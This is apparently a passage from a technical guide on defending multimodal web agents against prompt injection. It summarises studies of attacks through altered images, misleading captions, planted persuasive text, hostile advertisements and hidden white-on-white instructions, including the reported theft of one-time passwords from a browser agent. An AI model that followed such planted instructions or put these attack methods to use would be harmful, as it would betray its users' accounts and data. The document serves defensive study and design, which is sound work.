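Checks that take less compute can come first. *SeaSlides* (2026) looks for errors in building the file, then runs scripts that catch problems such as blank pages, and finally has a model review the slides visually. For this chart, the harness would confirm that the file opens, compare the figures with their source, and then inspect the image. If it made that image in LibreOffice and the user will open the slide in PowerPoint, the report should mention the difference, because a different font could push the legend back over the bars.

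## Limiting attacks through images and page text

The misread values and false success reports covered so far can happen by accident, but someone who controls part of what an agent sees can also cause them on purpose. A seller can edit a product's photo and description, an advertiser can fill a box on another company's page, and anyone can send the user an email. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in such content to divert the agent from the user's goal. An attacker may also just give the agent false information, such as a wrong price.

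### Why a captioner gives attackers another target

Vision networks respond to patterns that people don't notice, so an alteration too faint to see can completely change a network's output. Suppose an agent uses a captioner, and a seller alters the photo of a bicycle this way. The user sees the same bicycle, but the caption now describes it as the cheapest on the site, or contains an instruction to add it to the cart. The language model receives the caption as ordinary text, in the place where accurate descriptions usually appear, and often treats it as accurate.

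A captioner can also be easier to study than the language model that reads its captions. Many captioners have downloadable weights, so an attacker can run a private copy and see how it responds to an image. Attackers can't do this with commercial language models, although attacks developed on other models sometimes work on them.

How much an attacker can do depends on what the converter can output. A captioner can output any sentence, including an instruction. A detector with a serializer outputs only its own categories and numbers, so an altered image might make it report an empty checkbox as ticked but couldn't make it output a command. That protection disappears if the serializer also copies the labels of controls it finds, because the attacker may have written those labels.

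### Two hundred attacks on a web agent

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested agents with 200 attack tasks on working copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user who can edit only their own listing or post. They either add one piece of text or alter one image too slightly for people to notice. The image takes up less than 5 percent of the page. Some attacks try to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. Others try to make it take an action, such as adding the item to the cart or leaving a comment.

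The table gives results, in percent, for agents running on GPT-4o. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| What the attacker changes | Source of the captions | Captions that carried the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Open captioner | 92 | 31 |
| One image | GPT-4o itself | 38 | 19 |
| One image | No captions | – | 10 |
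| One piece of text | – | – | 40 |

Planted text worked best, even though every task required the agent to look at the screenshot. This fits the earlier finding that models often abandon what they read on the screen when text contradicts it. With an open captioner, an attacker who could change only an image did nearly as well as one who could add text.

The attacks behind the 31 and 10 percent results used different methods, because the attacker could study the open captioner directly but not GPT-4o. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure the effect of captions alone. The 19 and 10 percent results are easier to compare, because both came from the same kind of attack on the same closed model. Captions still nearly doubled the success rate in that comparison.

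Wu and colleagues also ran a simplified test of when image attacks work on a closed model. The attacks succeeded 29 to 55 percent of the time when no text described the original picture, and 13 to 38 percent when accurate text did. They also worked better when the picture filled more of the screenshot. An accurate description therefore gives some protection, but on a shopping site the seller usually supplies both the picture and the description.

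These rates apply to agents that have already encountered an attack and don't show how often an agent would encounter one in ordinary use. Each trial began on the page with the altered content and used a task that a capable agent could complete without interference. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparisons between designs are more useful than the percentages.

### Following an attack through the agent

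Wu and colleagues draw an agent as a graph. Each component, such as the captioner or the language model that picks actions, is a point, and an arrow (or edge) shows where its output goes. They weight each edge by how much of the attack passes along it.

For a single output c, such as one caption, they ask how likely the attack is to succeed if everything after that point follows c perfectly and the attacker interferes no further. They call this AdvIn(c). In their test environment it is always 0 or 1, because a caption either points to the attacker's goal or doesn't. The weight of an edge e is the average over all the outputs that pass along it:

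λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

In their example, 80 percent of the captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, so the edge from the captioner to the language model has a weight of 0.8. The language model follows these captions half the time, so the edge that carries its actions has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The first weight stays at 0.8 even though this language model ignores half of these captions, because one that followed them all would pursue the attacker's goal 80 percent of the time.

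A component makes the agent safer if the weight falls as the attack passes through it. With the open captioner, the weight fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so GPT-4o acted on roughly a third of the bad captions. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the weight fell from 0.38 to 0.19, so it acted on about half of the bad ones. The open captioner made the agent easier to attack because it produced many more bad captions, even though GPT-4o acted on a smaller share of them. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o also received the altered image in the screenshot.

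A developer can apply the method by logging captions and actions separately during an attack test. The weight on the captioner's output doesn't depend on the language model, so the developer can reuse it when comparing language models that use the same captioner.

### When an added check helps the attacker

Some agents have an evaluator, a model that reviews a finished attempt and can reject it with feedback for a second try. Others search through several possible actions and use a model called a value function to score each one. Both methods usually improve performance on ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues tested them with the open captioner, giving each component either an accurate caption or one that carried the attack. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

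| Captions that carry the attack go to | Agent with evaluator | Agent with value function |
|---|---|---|
| The model that acts, with no added check | 31 | 31 |
| Only the model that acts | 25 | 26 |
| Both the model that acts and the check | 36 | 38 |
| Only the check | 8 | 8 |

When the captions were accurate, the evaluator stopped some of the attacks. The first attempt achieved the attacker's goal in 31 percent of tasks, and the evaluator accepted that result in 18 percent of all tasks. Second attempts achieved the attacker's goal in another 7 percent, so the attacks succeeded in 25 percent of tasks overall.

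An evaluator that received the bad captions accepted harmful first attempts in 21 percent of tasks instead of 18. It also rejected some harmless attempts and wrote feedback that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. The total share of tasks in which the attack succeeded rose to 36 percent, so second attempts must have contributed about 15 points, and the agent would have been safer without the evaluator.

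The difference between 31 and 36 percent is only ten tasks out of 200, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But the value function shows the same pattern, and the last row shows that a compromised check can cause some harm on its own.

A completion checker of the kind described earlier reads the same planted text as the agent if it looks at the same web page. A checker that queries the shop's order records is safer, as long as the attacker can't fill in the fields it reads. Attackers usually can't fill in an order's price or quantity, but they can fill in a product's name or a customer's comment.

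### Defences against altered captions

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the captioner attack, which succeeded 31 percent of the time without them. Telling GPT-4o to trust the image when it conflicted with the text and to ignore instructions in the page did not help, and neither did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict. A similar instruction had a large effect on GPT-5.4 in the tests of accidental mismatches, but that was a newer model, and the wrong text there wasn't written to persuade it of anything. Rewording the untrusted text before the agent read it lowered the attack's success rate to 27.5 percent, a difference of seven tasks.

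Checking the images one by one worked much better, cutting the success rate of captioner attacks to near zero. The harness sends each image on the page to GPT-4o separately for captioning and overrides the supplied text if it conflicts with GPT-4o's caption. Checking every image is expensive because 70 percent of the pages had more than ten. A harness could lower the cost by checking only the images that the next action depends on.

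An attacker who knew about the check could target GPT-4o, whose captions the check relies on, instead of the open captioner. A different attack had already corrupted 38 percent of GPT-4o's captions. The graph method gives an upper limit of 38 percent for this attack, which the attacker would reach only if the agent acted on every bad caption. The consistency gate, which compares a control's label with its picture, would approve a planted button whose label and appearance match.

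Developers can also harden the vision encoder by training it to give similar outputs for slightly different images. This defense acts before a false caption is generated. It does nothing against text that an attacker plants in plain view, because an accurate encoder will read it correctly. It also doesn't guarantee stable outputs under ordinary changes such as blur, as the earlier LLaVA example showed.

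Training the language model to resist such attacks may matter more. The captioner attack succeeded 67 percent of the time against the older GPT-4V and 31 percent against GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on an instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to prioritize instructions from the developer and user over instructions in the content it reads.

### Planted text, with and without screenshots

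Tests from 2025 moved from altered images to text that anyone could post. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted persuasive text with a button or link in copies of six popular sites, such as Gmail and Amazon. The text was in places that users can edit, such as reviews and event details. They counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked, because the click took it to a page that the attacker fully controls.

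Across 630 combinations of task and planted text per model, the attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 also completed the most ordinary tasks, 89 percent, so its low rate wasn't due to an inability to act. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was also low, at 17 percent, but it completed only 22 percent of ordinary tasks and may have got stuck before it clicked anything.

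The wording of the planted text made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7 obeyed text presented as an administrator's policy, but it reported a friendlier version to the user as suspicious. When the team rewrote the text to mention the user's task, the average attack success rate rose from 3.3 to 18.6 percent on a calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 percent on a food delivery task. The samples are small, but they suggest that developers who test an agent only with generic attacks will underestimate the risk.

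The main tests gave agents only the accessibility tree. In a side test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site, Korgul and colleagues compared the tree alone with the tree plus a screenshot. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7 percent) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5 percent) with both. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to establish that screenshots make no difference. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 10, so adding screenshots could have doubled the attack's success rate. The model completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks in this test.

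*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference in how often agents clicked on an attacker's advertisement. The attacker buys the advertisement without knowing anything about the agent or its task, and uses it to claim that it is blocking the page and that the agent must click to remove it. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent clicked, on the same kind of test sites that Wu and colleagues used.

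| Model | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Numbered boxes on the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.9 | 66.7 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.5 | 67.1 | 39.8 |

Adding screenshots to the tree raised the success rate by 20 to 36 points for all three models. The kind of attack may explain why the two studies disagree. The advertisement was a pop-up, so a screenshot made its claim to be blocking the page more believable, while the planted text on the calendar site was inside an event's details and looked ordinary.

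Screenshots alone weren't reliably safer or more dangerous than screenshots combined with the accessibility tree. In browser tasks from OSWorld, adding the tree raised the attack success rate from 47.1 to 64.7 percent for Claude 3.7 and lowered it from 74.5 to 66.7 percent for Claude 3.5. These models are old, and the results are not a sound basis for choosing between screenshots and the tree. They do show that a second channel doesn't automatically protect an agent when the attacker's content appears in both.

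The injected advertisement barely affected whether agents finished the user's task, because they often clicked it and then continued. A user who checked only the result might never learn of the click. Even with a warning about this specific attack in the agent's prompt, the attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time.

#### Text that only the agent reads

Some attacks exist in only one channel. Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, a browser company, attacked Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, by hiding instructions in a page as white text on a white background and as HTML comments. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the instructions and took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

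White text on a white background is in the DOM but invisible in an ordinary screenshot. Faint alterations to a photo are in the screenshot but not in the DOM, which holds only the image's address and perhaps a description. Before the model reads the page, a harness can remove text that isn't visible on screen. That would stop instructions hidden in invisible text, but not instructions in an ordinary-looking review.

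### Results for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the most detailed recent figures. It groups results by type of work rather than by whether the attack arrived through images or text. The browser attacks, for instance, reached the model through both screenshots and page text.

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
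|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use through the screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the first three tests, an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios made 200 attempts at each one, an advantage real attackers rarely have. The safeguards in those tests are probes that check incoming content for planted instructions. In the browser test, a second safeguard checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both.

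Another test in the same document reverses the table's order, in which computer use appears much safer than coding. The test used 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and that the security company Gray Swan had collected. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases in computer use, 0.3 percent in coding and none in other tool use. Which channel is safer therefore depends on the attacker.

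In the test Gray Swan ran, Fable 5.1's overall rate was 1.0 percent after 15 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the other companies' public services may include their own safeguards.

#### An older model behind the new one

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on requests that a different model answered. When a request looks like risky cybersecurity or biology work, a safeguard passes it to an earlier Claude model. In the harder coding test, the safeguard passed about 64 percent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

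As with the compromised evaluator, a component added for safety gave attackers an easier route. The result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the safeguard selected which requests to pass on and may have passed on the most dangerous ones. It does give developers a reason to test attacks on the complete product, including any fallback models, as well as on its main model.

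#### How quickly the figures age

Attack success rates in computer use have fallen a long way. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in February 2026. By 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, while Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of 14. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough.

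In browser use, some of the progress came from software around the model. Anthropic found that attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 percent with its older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

Scores can also get worse without any change in the model. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, the test had more attacks and scenarios, and Anthropic listed the same model at 4.8 percent. In an earlier browser test of 129 scenarios, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5. In the September browser test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

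Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November. Prompt injection remains unsolved, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved.

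### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A low success rate can still be too high when an attack is easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 percent for a single attempt on Gray Swan's test, that email would divert about one agent on average. Most real attacks would be weaker than those Gray Swan selected, but a determined attacker could send more than a thousand emails.

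Vardanyan argues that even a 1 percent failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking and company systems. Detecting attacks makes them less likely to succeed, but the same kind of attack remains possible. Vardanyan therefore wants code, not the language model's judgement, to limit what an agent can do.

#### Permissions

Suppose an agent has to collect receipts from the user's email and enter the total on an expenses website. The harness can let it read only messages that contain receipts and open only the expenses site, without giving it a tool for sending email. A planted instruction in one of the receipts could still make the agent enter the wrong total, but it couldn't make the agent forward the inbox to a stranger.

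Browsers normally stop one website's code from reading another site's data. An agent that acts as the user on every site gets around this protection, as Comet did. Granting the agent access to specific sites for each task restores part of the protection, but the agent then can't handle an unexpected step on any other site.

Limiting the types of action an agent can take isn't enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a simple click can confirm a destructive action, while a command or a call to a programming interface usually carries more authority but is easier to audit. A harness can block a "send payment" command by name, but it may not be able to tell which click on a web page sends a payment. In that case, the limit has to be on the account. For example, the user could give the agent a login that can prepare payments but not approve them.

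#### Confirmation

The harness should require the user's approval before the agent does anything with serious or lasting consequences, such as paying, deleting, sending private data or changing who has access to an account. Approval prompts should be rare, because people who see one for every click will probably start approving without reading.

The harness should read the actual recipient and amount from the form or the program state and show them in the confirmation prompt. The agent's own summary isn't reliable, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may sincerely describe the payment as the one the user requested.

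Asking the user to confirm an action helps less when the user can't see what is wrong. If an altered photo makes the agent wrongly pick a bicycle as the best match, the user sees an order that looks reasonable. As a second protection, developers can favour actions that can be undone, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message.

#### Separating trusted from untrusted content

An agent's input mixes the user's request with page text, captions and tool results that other people may have written. Marking the boundaries between them in the prompt was part of the defence that failed to protect GPT-4o. A stronger design uses two models. The first reads the receipts, has no tools, and may return only an amount, a date and a currency. The harness checks the format of each value. The second model has the tools but receives only those values, so an instruction hidden in a receipt never reaches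 it.

Any field that allows free text, such as the shop's name, again gives attackers a way to pass instructions to the second model. The harness can keep such text away from that model and copy it into the form with ordinary code.

Separating the models stops planted commands, but false information can still get through. An altered receipt can make the first model read $480 instead of $48, and $480 is also in a valid format. The earlier check against the bank statement would catch this because the sender of the receipt can't edit the statement.

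The design suits tasks where the developer knows in advance which values the agent needs. An agent exploring an unfamiliar website has to read the page's labels to decide where to click, so some untrusted text must reach the model that acts. For this kind of exploration, narrow permissions and confirmation have to provide most of the protection.
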